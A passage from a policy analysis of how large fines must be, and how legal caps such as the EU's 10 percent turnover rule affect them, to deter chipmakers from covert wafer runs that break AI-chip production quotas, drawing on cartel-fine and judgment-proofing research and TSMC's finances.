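| Monnier and Combe | $1 billion × 5 / 0.2 | $25 billion |
| Five-year gain, five-year probability | $5 billion / 0.67 | $7.4 billion |
| Allain and colleagues | $1 billion / 0.2 | $5 billion |

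Dividing a five-year gain by a five-year probability removes most of the gap. The rest arises because detection ends the scheme. A company caught in the second year never earns the profits of the third, fourth and fifth, so its expected gain is less than $5 billion. Allain and colleagues have the better argument on this point.

Their model also includes the instability of cartels. Each member could secretly undercut the agreed price and take customers from the others, and a larger fine makes staying in the cartel less attractive relative to undercutting. But they set their benchmark for the hardest case, with very patient members who gain almost nothing by undercutting, where the fine needed is the same as for one member deciding whether to stay. Instability could make real cartels collapse at lower fines, but the $5 billion in the table doesn't depend on it.

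Their claim that most fines are sufficient is less secure. It depends heavily on the overcharge, the percentage by which the cartel raised prices, and they had to assume that figure. If it was 13 percent and demand was not very sensitive to price (an elasticity of 1 or less), 52 to 63 percent of the fines were high enough. If it was 20 percent, only 40 to 44 percent were. For most firms, they also used the fine before any reduction for cooperating with investigators, which is more than many firms paid.

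### One company or several

For a single company making one covert run, the dispute about duration hardly matters. The gain G and the probability p both refer to the whole run, so the payment needed is G / p. Wils treats an expected fine above the expected gain as necessary to deter a single offender.

A company that exceeds its quota every year is closer to the cartel in Allain and colleagues' model, because it can also decide each year whether to continue. The model assumes that a cartel that stops without being caught never pays a fine, but chips found in a data centre could expose a chipmaker years after it stopped. If the fine were a flat sum, a company that had already cheated would risk little more by cheating again, so each year's covert wafers need their own penalty.

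Confiscating all the accumulated profit would provide some of this increase, but slowly. Allain and colleagues calculate that if the yearly chance of detection is 15 percent, confiscation alone begins to deter a cartel after about six years, when one more year's profit is no longer worth risking all the earlier profit. By then, the customers of a chipmaker secretly breaking the quota would have been using the chips for years.

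The comparison with cartels is weaker when a foundry and a designer cheat together. Cartel members are competitors who can each profit by taking the others' customers, but a foundry and a designer are supplier and customer, so neither has that temptation. They could still cheat each other, because no court would enforce a secret payment for covert wafers. But they already do business worth billions, and the designer could hide the payment in the price of lawful wafers or pay in advance. Unless one of them has a reason to report the other, their arrangement may be more stable than a cartel.

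According to Wils, fines are enough to deter an offence by a group if the expected fines exceed the expected gain, either for all members together or for each one separately. Lower fines may also work, because a group whose members don't trust each other may break up. A government would be unwise to count on that, since a foundry and a designer have good ways to build trust.

The designer could reimburse a foundry whose fine was based only on its own small profit, so the fines across the group must total more than G / p, which is $10 billion when p is 0.5. How the total is divided makes little difference to deterrence as long as the members can compensate one another and each can pay its share. A $10 billion fine on the designer would deter as well as a $5 billion fine on each company, but only if the designer has $10 billion to lose.

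## Finding out how much a chipmaker can pay

A chipmaker's published accounts give a first estimate of how large a fine it could pay. That estimate may be too high, because a company that fears a fine can move money and factories out of reach before anyone imposes one.

### Where a larger fine stops working

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the example of someone with $30,000, who treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. His model is about accidents. A firm spends an amount x on precautions, and the more it spends, the lower the probability π(x) of an accident that causes harm h. The best choice for society is the x that minimises

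x + π(x) × h,

the cost of the precautions plus the expected harm. A firm that had to pay for all the harm would choose the same x. But if the firm's assets, y, are smaller than h, an accident can cost it only y, so a firm that cares only about its average profit minimises x + π(x) × y instead. It then spends too little on precautions, and if y is low enough it spends nothing. One of Shavell's examples is an electricity company with $100 million of assets, which might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

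The same reasoning applies to a deliberate offence. If W is the most a company can lose, the deterrence test becomes

p × (the smaller of F and W) > G.

A fine can therefore deter a company that could not pay it in full. If the fine is $25 billion, the company has $12 billion and p is 0.5, its expected loss is $6 billion, which is more than a gain of $5 billion. The fine fails to deter only when W is below G / p. Shavell found that under the negligence rule, where a firm that takes proper care owes nothing, a firm takes proper care even when its assets fall somewhat short of the harm. A quota resembles that rule because a chipmaker that keeps to it pays no fine.

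Five years earlier, the law professor John Coffee had described the case in which W is too small, which he called the "deterrence trap" (*No Soul to Damn*, 1981). He imagined a corporation with $10 million that could gain $1 million from a crime. If the risk of being caught is 8 percent, the fine needed to deter the crime is $12.5 million, more than the corporation owns. Courts can imprison a person who cannot pay, but not a corporation.

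Rearranging the test shows that a fine can work only if the detection probability is at least G / W. This minimum is 10 percent in Coffee's example, and the table lists it for the $5 billion covert run.

| Most the company can lose (W) | Lowest p at which a fine can deter |
|---|---|
| $5 billion | None, since even certain detection only cancels the gain |
| $8 billion | 0.63 |
| $25 billion | 0.2 |
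| $50 billion | 0.1 |
| $200 billion | 0.025 |

Coffee thought the trap would be common because most corporate crimes are easy to conceal, and victims often don't know that a company has harmed them. He thought price-fixing was easier to expose than an offence inside one firm because it can involve dozens of companies and many employees who know about it. A covert wafer run needs only a few cooperating companies, so it falls somewhere in between.

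He also predicted cases with a gain of $10 million and a detection risk below 10 percent, where deterrence would require fines above $100 million. He wrote that few corporations, if any, could pay that much. TSMC earned that much in less than ten hours in the third quarter of 2026. Whether a company is in the trap depends on how large the gain is relative to the company's size.

### What TSMC could pay

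A company can most easily pay a fine from the cash it already holds, followed by the cash it generates each year, the money it can borrow, and the value of the business itself.

TSMC held NT$3,134 billion in cash on 30 June 2026, or $98.2 billion at that day's exchange rate, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). It also held about $12 billion in securities that it could sell quickly. TSMC (2026) reported total assets of $293.7 billion and equity, the assets left after subtracting all liabilities, of $202.8 billion, so its liabilities were $90.9 billion. It could have paid all of them and still had about $19 billion in cash and securities.

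TSMC's profits could replace that cash quickly. It reported a net profit of NT$572.5 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and NT$706.6 billion for the second. Adding NT$763.1 billion for the third quarter gives NT$2.04 trillion for the nine months, which matches the figure in Infobae's *TSMC eleva un 68,5% el beneficio hasta septiembre* (2026). The Tribune's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (2026) gives the third-quarter profit as $23.86 billion, which is about $260 million a day.

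Much of this profit goes into new factories. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus what it spends on plants and equipment. According to the data site TickerLeague, TSMC's free cash flow was NT$1.19 trillion (about $37 billion) in the year to June 2026, roughly half its profit for that year.

The table compares the four payments in the $5 billion example with these figures.

| Payment needed | Detection probability p | Share of cash and securities | Share of yearly free cash flow | Days of third-quarter profit |
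|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5.6 billion | 0.9 | 5% | 15% | 22 |
| $10 billion | 0.5 | 9% | 27% | 39 |
| $25 billion | 0.2 | 23% | 67% | 96 |
| $50 billion | 0.1 | 45% | 134% | 193 |

TSMC could survive all four. The $50 billion payment would leave it with about $60 billion in cash and securities, and it could free another $25 billion by postponing about five months of spending on plants and equipment. *台积电法说会* (张 2026), a report on the company's October earnings call, states that TSMC kept its plan to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on them in 2026. Postponing that spending would shift part of the burden to chip buyers, because the new factories would open later.

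TSMC could also borrow the largest payment, $50 billion, which would raise its liabilities from 31 to 48 percent of its assets. At 5 percent interest, the loan would cost $2.5 billion a year, or about ten days of profit. Coffee expected banks to avoid lending large sums to a recently convicted company, especially when lawsuits and further investigations might follow. That concern seems less relevant to a company that earns as much as TSMC, but it would matter a great deal for a weaker one.

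The value of a business as a going concern is what a buyer would pay for the working company, rather than for its buildings and machines separately. TSMC's accounts understate this value because they record what it paid for its factories, less wear, and leave out most of the value of its expertise and customers. If TSMC earned its third-quarter profit in every quarter and a buyer paid ten times the yearly total, the company would be worth about $950 billion. Authorities could collect most of that only by selling the company or taking its shares, and the value would fall if customers left after a conviction.

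A foreign government might be able to collect much less than Taiwan's could. A court can normally seize only what a company owns within its jurisdiction, or what customers there owe it. TSMC's customers owed it NT$436 billion, about $13.7 billion, at the end of June. Even if a foreign court could seize all of that money, it could collect a $10 billion fine but not a $25 billion one, unless TSMC also had factories or bank accounts in that country.

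These estimates go out of date quickly. TSMC's equity grew 19 percent in six months, from NT$5,461 billion in its *2025Q4 Consolidated Financial Statements* to NT$6,474 billion. It could also shrink in a downturn. The Straits Times quoted Zavier Wong, an analyst at the broker eToro, as saying that chipmakers would quickly feel a slowdown in AI spending.

A strict quota might slow TSMC's business. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, supplied 68 percent of its revenue in the third quarter, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. If a quota and a weaker market together halved TSMC's profit, the company would need more than a year to earn $50 billion, instead of about six months.

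The payment needed to deter a much larger covert run could exceed even TSMC's resources. A run ten times as large would earn $50 billion, and at a detection probability of 0.1 the payment would have to be $500 billion, more than twice the company's equity. But the run would take about 117,000 wafers, close to a third of what the four big American designers used in 2025. Inspectors would have to do very poor work to miss a run of that size, so the detection probability should be much higher than 0.1.

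For a company this rich, the greater doubt is whether the fine would influence the people who decide. Coffee argued that a manager's interests can differ sharply from the company's. A 40 percent risk of being caught might be too high for the company. But a middle manager with a 50 percent chance of losing his job if he misses a profit target may still commit the crime, because the company pays the fine and he keeps his job. A TSMC plant manager under pressure to fill an important customer's order could be in that position, even though TSMC would lose badly from a covert run.

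### What a smaller maker could pay

The small maker in this example has yearly sales of $10 billion, which is in the range of SMIC, China's largest foundry. Its finances are assumptions, not figures from SMIC's accounts. Suppose it earns a net profit of $0.8 billion a year and holds $3 billion in cash. It spends all the cash its operations generate on new equipment, so it has no free cash flow. Banks would lend it another $1 billion, and a buyer would pay ten times its yearly profit, or $8 billion, for the whole business.

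With cash and a loan, this company could raise $4 billion. The smallest payment in the example is $5.6 billion, or seven years of the company's profit. Authorities could collect that much by forcing the sale of the business, but the company would not survive as an independent firm. No sale would raise $10 billion, let alone $25 billion or $50 billion. The table of detection probabilities shows that a fine could deter a company with $8 billion to lose only if p is above 0.63. The company would also have to believe that the authorities would take everything.

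More generous assumptions would not change the result much at lower values of p. If the small maker were as rich as TSMC in proportion to its sales, it would have about $6.3 billion in cash and securities and $11.6 billion in equity. It could pay $5.6 billion from its own funds and might be able to pay $10 billion by borrowing. The $25 billion payment would still be more than twice its equity. Few chipmakers are likely to be that rich, since TSMC kept 51 percent of its third-quarter revenue as net profit.

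How much the small maker can pay depends heavily on whether it still has the $5 billion gain when it is caught. If it has all of it, most of the $5.6 billion payment would come out of that gain, and the company would survive paying the remaining $0.6 billion from its own money. At a detection probability of 0.5, it would need $5 billion of its own money, which is more than it could raise without selling the business. Counting the gain lowers the minimum detection probability at which a fine can work from G / W to G / (W + G), or from 0.63 to 0.38 for this company.

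A foundry paid only its usual wafer price, however, would receive less than 3 percent of the gain, so a fine on the foundry alone would have to come almost entirely from money it had earned lawfully. The seller of the finished accelerators might be as rich as Nvidia, or a trading company with few assets.

Evidence on past offenders suggests that many companies could have paid far more than courts demanded. *Antitrust Sanctions and the Firm's Ability to Pay* (Plante, Craycraft and Gallo, 1997) compared the fines of 386 firms convicted of price-fixing between 1955 and 1993 with seven accounting measures of ability to pay, from the funds generated by current operations to total equity. A firm that loses its total equity is technically bankrupt, because it owes as much as it owns.

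Most of the firms could have paid the fines that courts imposed, and in many cases they could also have paid the optimal fine in Gary Becker's theory. Plante and colleagues concluded that fines this easy to pay may be too small to deter, even when the authorities detect the crime.

That finding weakens the idea that limited assets are always the main obstacle to adequate fines, but it applies less well to a small chipmaker. Whether a firm can pay an adequate fine depends on how the gain divided by p compares with its wealth, and a single covert run could earn a small chipmaker more than six years of lawful profit. Few price-fixers can have faced a gain that large relative to their ordinary business.

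### Putting assets out of reach

So far, the calculations have treated a company's wealth as fixed. A company that expects a large penalty can deliberately arrange to have less.

New York's taxi owners shielded their assets from accident victims in the 1990s, when taxi and livery accidents rose by 41 percent and many victims could not collect the damages courts had awarded them. A taxi business's most valuable asset was its medallion, a licence worth about $275,000. Owners often borrowed so much against their medallions that a victim who seized one got little money from it. Owners of large fleets also split them into many companies, each with only two or three medallions. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) describes these tactics and models the borrowing.

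In their example, an owner borrows $300 to buy a medallion. The medallion keeps its value, and the business earns another $200. An accident would cause $1,000 of harm, more than the business is worth. The owner can cut the risk of an accident from 20 to 10 percent by taking precautions that cost $18 in effort. These precautions are worthwhile for society because they prevent an average of $100 in harm, but whether the owner takes them depends on how much an accident would cost the owner.

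| How the owner borrows | What the owner loses in an accident | Value to the owner of a 10-point lower risk | Does the owner take precautions? | What the victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300, lender paid before victims | $200 | $20 | Yes | $200 |
| $300, victims paid before lender | $167 | $16.70 | No | $500 |
| $500, lender paid before victims | $0 | $0 | No | $0 |

In the example, a lender with first claim makes a safe loan and charges no interest. If victims come first, the lender risks losing the money and charges about 11 percent, so the owner must repay $333 and has less to lose. Che and Spier therefore conclude that a moderate amount of secured debt, which gives a lender first claim on particular assets, can improve behaviour. Secured debt does harm when the owner borrows against everything, including the future $200, and then spends or hides the money.

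A loan doesn't weaken deterrence as long as the money stays in the company, because the loan adds as much cash as debt. Suppose instead that the small maker borrowed $6 billion against its factories and paid the money to its shareholders. The business would still be worth $8 billion, but lenders would have first claim on $6 billion of it, so a fine could take only $2 billion. If the $5 billion covert gain had also left the company, the company would lose less than that gain to a fine even if detection were certain. Che and Spier cite the law professor Lynn LoPucki, who in 1996 described how large companies could combine secured debt with payments to shareholders in this way.

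Paying dividends can also put money out of a court's reach, without a loan. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, by van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), models firms that own less than the damage they might cause. If such a firm acts in its shareholders' interests, it pays out spare money at once, because an accident would otherwise expose that money to claims. TSMC instead keeps $110 billion in cash and securities, which a court could take.

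A chipmaker could also use subsidiaries to limit its loss. The law normally treats each company as separate, so a parent doesn't have to pay a claim against its subsidiary unless a court "pierces the corporate veil" and holds the parent responsible. Che and Spier mention a 1966 case in which a cab owner had put each cab in its own company, and the court would not pierce the veil merely because the companies had so little money. A chipmaker could likewise put one factory in a subsidiary that owned the machines but held little cash, while the parent kept the profits.

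Joint ventures divide responsibility in a similar way. TSMC has some subsidiaries with outside shareholders, whose stakes it valued at $1.3 billion in June 2026. According to 张's report, TSMC was also discussing using capacity at Terafab, a chip factory project associated with Elon Musk. TSMC's chief executive said several forms of cooperation were possible but TSMC would have to operate the plant. If TSMC ran a factory that another company owned, a law that fined only the owner would take nothing from TSMC, and a law that fined only TSMC would leave the owner its share of the gain.

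The oil industry shows how companies can prepare for liability. In 1990, the US Oil Pollution Act effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills. According to van 't Veld and colleagues, Royal Dutch/Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced that they would ship less oil to the United States in vessels they owned or managed. Refiners began to avoid owning the oil until it reached their plants. One Texas trader offered to own the oil during the voyage, and so carry the liability, for at least 10 cents a barrel.

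Shipowners also divided their fleets among single-ship companies, whose share of ocean-going tankers in the American trade rose from 29.6 percent in 1980 to 45.5 percent in 1991. The Act cannot have caused all of that rise, because the law changed only near the end of the period. Some owners may already have feared liability or had other reasons to own ships separately.

Broader studies of American industry find similar behaviour, though not everywhere. In a 1990 study that Che and Spier cite, Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins attributed a 20 percent increase in the number of small corporations between 1967 and 1980 to large companies handing risky activities to small ones. Their estimate depends on separating the effect of liability from everything else that encouraged small firms in those years. Che and Spier also cite a 2002 study by Brooks, who found that oil companies had, overall, brought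 more of their business in-house as their liability increased. A company may prefer to control a dangerous activity itself if it doesn't trust a contractor to be careful.

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) tests whether protecting parent companies from liability changes what their subsidiaries do. In 1998, the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies responsible for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. The decision changed the rule in only some parts of the country, so the paper compares plants whose parents gained protection with plants whose parents did not. Toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 percent at the plants with newly protected parents, apparently because those plants invested less in pollution control and not because they produced more.

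This is better evidence of cause and effect than the count of small corporations, because a court decision changed the protection while the companies stayed much the same. The effect was modest, a 5 to 9 percent change in emissions. Most of those plants' pollution would have happened under either rule, and pollution is usually a by-product of saving money. A covert wafer run is a deliberate scheme with billions at stake, so the change in emissions is a poor guide to how many chipmakers would use a subsidiary to hide such a run.

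James J. White, another law professor, disagreed with LoPucki in 1998, arguing that large listed companies rarely make themselves judgment-proof. Che and Spier cite a study of bankrupt companies by Warren and Westbrook. Secured loans made up 61.2 percent of those companies' debt, but only 8.8 percent of the companies had outstanding lawsuits and another 7.5 percent had court judgments registered against their property. Secured borrowing is therefore common among companies with no obvious claim to avoid, so a regulator could not treat it as a sign of guilt.

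White's view fits TSMC well. Moving most of its wealth out of the company would make it harder for TSMC to build factories and would alarm customers who depend on it for years at a time. Its plants are also too few and too conspicuous to divide among dozens of small companies. But a smaller foundry has less reputation to protect, and a chipmaker with a single controlling owner could pay out its cash without persuading other shareholders.

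Companies further down the supply chain are the most likely to deliberately keep too little money to pay a fine. A trading company could make an offer like the Texas trader's, buying covert accelerators from the designer, selling them and passing the profit on. It would own the chips when the offence was easiest to prove. If it had $50 million of its own when investigators arrived, and had already passed the $5 billion profit to its partners, the largest fine it could pay would be 1 percent of the gain.

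## Choosing the legal ceiling: the EU's 10 percent rule and its alternatives

Even if a company could pay a fine large enough to deter it, regulators cannot impose that fine if the legal maximum is lower. Legislators writing a quota law would probably adapt a limit from a law they already have, and the EU's cap on competition fines is a common model.

### How the 10 percent rule works

Article 23(2) of Regulation 1/2003 lets the European Commission fine companies that form cartels or abuse a dominant position. It caps each company's fine at 10 percent of its total turnover in the previous business year, as the National Law Review reports. The regulation has applied since 1 May 2004, according to EUR-Lex (2009), the EU's legal database, and the law it replaced had contained the same fining provisions since 1962.

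Turnover here means all sales, not only those of the products involved in the offence. The European Commission adds up the sales of the highest parent company it holds liable and all that parent's subsidiaries. A chipmaker could not lower its cap by putting one factory in a small subsidiary if the parent had decisive influence over the subsidiary at the time. Under EU case law, two companies are not a single business merely because the same person or family owns both, so someone who owned a foundry and a separate trading company might keep the foundry's sales out of the trading company's cap.

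An offender's cap does not always rise when a larger group buys it. The Commission fined YKK Stocko Fasteners, a member of a fastener cartel, €19.25 million. That was far more than 10 percent of the company's own turnover, because the Commission had based the cap on the turnover of the whole YKK group. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that the cap on the fine for the years before YKK bought Stocko had to be based on Stocko's own turnover.

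The cap is based on turnover in the business year before the Commission's decision, which may come long after the offence. If the large maker's yearly turnover fell from $175 billion to $87.5 billion before the decision, its cap would fall from $17.5 billion to $8.75 billion. With a detection probability of 0.5, a fine at the lower cap would no longer deter the $5 billion run. But a company cannot escape a fine by selling its business and reporting no turnover, because the Court has let the Commission use an earlier, normal year instead.

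The cap applies to each infringement separately, according to the European Commission's 2011 factsheet *Fines for breaking EU Competition Law*. EU courts treat a series of acts under one plan as a single infringement, so a company that broke a quota for five years under one plan would face one cap. A quota law could instead make each quarter's overrun a separate offence. Four offences would raise the large maker's limit to $70 billion, but the small maker's only to $4 billion, which is still less than the gain.

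The Commission applies the 10 percent cap only after calculating the rest of the fine. It starts with up to 30 percent of one year's relevant sales and multiplies that by the number of years the offence lasted. For a cartel, it adds an "entry fee" of 15 to 25 percent of a year's sales, so that even a short offence is costly. It can then raise the total for a repeat offender or lower it for a minor participant. In the $5 billion example, the seller's covert sales are 175,000 accelerators at $35,000 each, or about $6.1 billion. At the highest rates, a one-year offence would produce a fine of 55 percent of sales, or about $3.4 billion, before those adjustments and the cap.

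The Commission applies reductions for cooperating after the cap. If the small maker had sold the accelerators, the cap would cut its fine from $3.4 billion to $1 billion, and a 50 percent reduction for giving evidence would then cut it to $0.5 billion. If the Commission applied the reduction first, the fine would fall to $1.7 billion and the cap would bring it to $1 billion, so the company would gain nothing by cooperating.

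The $3.4 billion is less than the $5 billion gain, so the cap is not the only weakness. The percentages suit price-fixing, where the illegal profit is usually a modest share of sales, but the profit on a covert accelerator is about 82 percent of its price. The Commission's 2006 guidelines allow it to raise a fine above the estimated illegal gain, but not above the cap. *European Antitrust in Search of the Perfect Fine* concludes that the guidelines can produce a fully deterrent fine except where that fine would exceed 10 percent of turnover.

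### The case for a cap

The Court of Justice explained the cap in *Dansk Rørindustri and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2005), case C-189/02 P, an appeal by members of a cartel in district heating pipes. It held that the cap is meant to prevent fines that a company, given its size, foreseeably could not pay, and that this purpose is separate from the gravity and duration of the offence. The Court accepted that turnover is only an approximate and imperfect measure of size. A company whose calculated fine exceeds the cap pays less than it otherwise would for its conduct.

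The cap matters most to specialised companies. The Irish Times' *EU rethinks fines despite court backing* reports that in the same case ABB, a Swiss engineering group, received a €65 million fine, equal to 0.25 percent of its annual income, while smaller companies paid a far greater share of theirs. A small firm may sell little except the product in the cartel, so a fine on those sales takes a large part of its total income. The newspaper also reports that companies had occasionally gone out of business after such fines.

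A cap also lets lenders and investors predict the largest possible fine. In a judgment reproduced on the legal research site Lexploria, an EU court said the 10 percent ceiling was reasonable and placed a real limit on the Commission's discretion. The court thought that keeping fines within a known range could make them more effective, including as a deterrent.

Mistakes are another reason to limit fines, and chipmakers could easily make them. If a quota counted finished chips, a manufacturer whose yield unexpectedly rose from 60 to 65 percent would make about 8 percent more chips from the same wafers and could break the quota by accident. Bageri, Katsoulacos and Spagnolo (2013), in *The Distortive Effects of Antitrust Fines Based on Revenue*, cite work showing that the best fine can be low, or even zero, when authorities make errors and companies cannot tell in advance whether their conduct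 is harmful. They doubt that this applies to secret price-fixing, and it would hardly apply to a hidden wafer run.

The weakest argument for capping fines at a fixed percentage of turnover is that the cap keeps companies from going bankrupt. Bageri and colleagues repeat three objections to it by Buccirossi and Spagnolo. A fine that bankrupts one company may deter offences in many other industries. An efficient bankruptcy can pass the business to new owners, who may be more honest. And a law that spares financially weak companies encourages others to borrow so that they look weak too.

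Separately from the 10 percent cap, the European Commission can reduce a fine if the company proves that paying would seriously threaten its viability, that insolvency would destroy much of the value of its assets, and that there are special economic and social circumstances. A quota law could use a similar procedure to keep an important factory open without limiting fines on companies that can easily pay. TSMC, for example, could pay a $17.5 billion fine with about 16 percent of its cash and securities.

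### The cap applied to a covert run

The largest gain a cap can deter is the cap multiplied by p. The table shows this amount for the two example companies, and the percentage of turnover that would deter the $5 billion run.

| Detection probability p | Largest gain deterred, large maker | Largest gain deterred, small maker | Cap needed, large maker | Cap needed, small maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
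| 0.9 | $15.75 billion | $0.9 billion | 3.2% | 56% |
| 0.5 | $8.75 billion | $0.5 billion | 5.7% | 100% |
| 0.2 | $3.5 billion | $0.2 billion | 14% | 250% |
| 0.1 | $1.75 billion | $0.1 billion | 29% | 500% |

The cap deters the large maker from the run as long as the probability of detection, p, is above 0.29, which is a demanding but plausible standard for a plant with resident inspectors. The cap would not deter the small maker even if detection were certain, because the company would pay $1 billion and keep $4 billion. Even at a detection probability of 0.9, its cap would have to be more than half its yearly turnover to deter it.

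A law could improve these results by confiscating the gain separately and applying the cap only to the fine on top. The cap would then be high enough to deter the large maker whenever p was above 0.22, and the small maker whenever p was above 0.83. The EU does not separate the two, so the whole payment has to fit within the 10 percent cap.

The rule caps each company's fine separately, so the caps add up when several companies cheat together. A foundry with $175 billion in sales and a designer of the same size could together pay up to $35 billion. A trading company set up for the run would add almost nothing, because its cap would be about $0.6 billion even if all $6.1 billion of covert sales fell in the year before the decision.

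### When more wafers cost nothing extra

A penalty should also give a company that has already broken the rule a reason not to break it further. Economists call this marginal deterrence, and it disappears once the fine reaches the cap.

At $429,000 of profit per wafer and p of 0.5, the fine has to be at least $858,000 for each covert wafer. The large maker's fine would reach its $17.5 billion cap after about 20,400 wafers, and each wafer after that would add profit but no fine. A run of 30,000 wafers would earn $12.9 billion against an expected fine of $8.75 billion, for an average gain of about $4.1 billion. The small maker would reach its cap after fewer than 1,200 wafers, so a run of 1,000 would be a bad bet but a run of 11,700 would be a very good one.

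Larger runs are easier to detect and need more memory, which would discourage some of them. But the fine itself would push an offender to choose a large breach over a small one.

Houba, Motchenkova and Wen (2011), in *Antitrust Enforcement and Marginal Deterrence*, ask how authorities should set fines when the law forbids bankrupting the offender and the ceiling is therefore too low to deter. In their model, a cartel chooses how far to raise its price. They conclude that mild offences should carry no fine and that the fine should rise to the ceiling for the worst offence, so that the cartel earns no more from a severe offence than from a mild one.

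For a chipmaker, suppose that V is the profit it would expect from its largest possible run if it faced the maximum fine. Houba and colleagues' approach sets the fine at zero for any run that gains less than V. For larger runs,

fine = (G − V) / p.

If the large maker, at p of 0.2, could earn at most $5 billion by cheating, the maximum fine of $17.5 billion would cost it $3.5 billion on average, so V is $1.5 billion. It could earn that much from a run of about 3,500 wafers if there were no fine. If the fine rose from zero at 3,500 wafers to $17.5 billion at 11,700, the company would gain nothing by making more than 3,500. This schedule could therefore reduce the run by 70 percent without raising the cap. The small maker, at p of 0.5, could still make about 10,500 wafers without a fine, a reduction of only 10 percent.

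No quota agreement could adopt this schedule as it stands. The 3,500 wafers would yield about 52,000 accelerators, whereas the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. The model assumes that a smaller offence does much less harm, which is more plausible for a small price increase than for thousands of hidden accelerators. Houba and colleagues agree that ceilings should generally rise. Their result is still a reason to avoid high minimum fines for small overruns, because a company that accidentally exceeded its quota would then have less to lose by going further.

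### Fines that follow revenue

A turnover cap depends on a company's sales, not on its gain from the offence. Bageri and colleagues identify three distortions that arise when fines or caps depend on revenue.

Companies with many products face higher caps than specialised ones. Samsung, which also sells phones, would risk a larger fine for the same covert production run than a foundry that makes only chips. A company could avoid entering other markets to keep its cap low, though Bageri and colleagues do not believe this happens often.

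Revenue-based fines also hit low-margin companies harder. Bageri and colleagues compared yearly revenue with profit at companies that the Commission had convicted. Revenue was 5.8 times profit at Nippon Electric Glass and 117.4 times profit at Panasonic, so the same illegal profit could lead to a fine 20 times as large. Chips have high margins, so these fines would hit chipmakers less hard. The price of a covert B200 is only 1.2 times the profit on it, so a fine of 20 percent of the sale would take about a quarter of that profit.

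The same applies to whole companies. TSMC keeps about half its revenue as profit, so 10 percent of turnover is roughly ten weeks of profit. For the small maker in the example, it is 15 months of profit. The cap is therefore a much heavier burden on the small maker, but still too low to deter it.

The remaining distortion concerns cartels that fines fail to deter. Let R(Q) be the cartel's revenue from selling quantity Q, c the cost of each unit, β the chance of a fine, and φ the share of revenue that the fine takes. The cartel chooses Q to maximise

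(1 − βφ) × R(Q) − c × Q.

A fine based on revenue works like a tax on sales, so the cartel sells less at a higher price. It stops expanding output where the revenue from one more unit equals c / (1 − βφ) rather than the true unit cost c, where β is the chance of paying the fine and φ is the fine as a share of revenue. In one of Bageri and colleagues' simulations, the fine is 30 percent of revenue, the chance of paying it is 0.4 and the cartel lasts its full term. The cartel behaves as if its unit cost were about 34 instead of 30, and the benefit to buyers falls by a further 11 percent.

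*How the design of cartel fines affects prices* (Engilbertsson, Onderstal and Treuren, 2025) reports a laboratory test of this prediction. The 279 participants played competing sellers who could vote to form a cartel and discuss prices, at the risk of a fine. Depending on the group, the fine was based on revenue, profit or the overcharge, but the expected fine was the same size in every group.

Prices were highest, above the monopoly price, when the fine depended on revenue, and lowest when it depended on the overcharge. But participants formed cartels equally often under all three rules. The experiment suggests that the basis of a fine affects how offenders behave more than whether they offend, at least when the average cost of being caught stays the same.

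This distortion would help under a chip quota, where the harm comes from selling too much rather than, as with a cartel, too little. A fine that rises with covert sales would act as a tax on them, encouraging a seller with some control over its price to sell fewer chips. The benefit would end once the fine reached the cap, because additional sales would no longer raise it.

The EU and the United States both base cartel fines on sales but count those sales differently. Haucap, Karacuka and Inke (2025) explain in *An empirical inquiry into cartel overcharges and cartel fines* that American guidelines set the base fine at 20 percent of all sales during the cartel, while the EU multiplies a percentage of the last full year's sales by the number of years the cartel lasted. They put EU fines at up to 45 to 55 percent of affected sales. That range applies to a cartel that lasted one year, since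 the entry fee is charged only once. With steady sales over five years, the highest rate would be 35 percent of affected sales.

The European method gives much larger fines than the American one in a growing industry. If a company's covert sales were $1 billion, $2 billion and $4 billion in three successive years, the American base fine would be 20 percent of the $7 billion total, or $1.4 billion, before adjustments for the company's conduct. At the EU's highest rates, the fine would be $3.6 billion plus a $1 billion entry fee.

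Haucap and colleagues also tested whether the EU's stricter 2006 guidelines had any effect, using a database of 1,304 international cartels from 1990 to 2017. After the change, overcharges seem to have fallen in the EU compared with elsewhere. This is some evidence that raising fines can reduce overcharges even when the cap stays at 10 percent. The evidence is not strong, because the overcharge estimates come from many researchers using different methods and the database covers only cartels that were discovered. Haucap and colleagues also cite a 2008 study by Bolotova and Connor, which found that fines rise with affected sales but are lower for cartels with higher overcharges. A fine based on sales can therefore be too low for the most profitable offences.

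### Twice the gain or the loss

Bageri and colleagues would remove caps on fines or, if that is politically impossible, link the caps to illegal profit or harm, as the United States does. The American maximum for cartels is the largest of $100 million, twice the gain from the offence, or twice the loss to its victims. Section 3571(d) of Title 18 of the US Code sets the limits based on gain and loss for federal crimes in general.

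A maximum fine of twice the gain can deter only if p is above 0.5, whatever the size of the company or the run. For the $5 billion run, the maximum is $10 billion, ten times the small maker's EU-style cap. It also rises with each extra wafer, which preserves marginal deterrence. If the government also confiscated the gain, the total penalty would be $15 billion, which would deter when p was above one third.

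The statute refers to the gain of "any person", not only the defendant's. This suits a covert run, in which the foundry might earn $132 million and the seller nearly all the rest of the gain. An American appeals court counted the gains of every cartel member when it upheld a $500 million fine on AU Optronics, a Taiwanese maker of display panels.

The difficulty is proving the amount. Under a 2012 Supreme Court decision, a jury must find, beyond reasonable doubt, any fact that raises the maximum criminal fine. The statute also lets a judge abandon the calculation if it would unduly complicate or prolong sentencing. Lawyers would argue over yields, component costs and the price that secret buyers paid. If prosecutors could prove only half of the $5 billion, the maximum would fall to $5 billion, and the run would be worth trying at any p below 1.

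Bageri and colleagues think economists can estimate illegal profits well enough, as they regularly do when courts award damages. But cartels sell openly at prices anyone can record, whereas a covert seller would hide its prices, so investigators might have to rely on the market price of similar chips.

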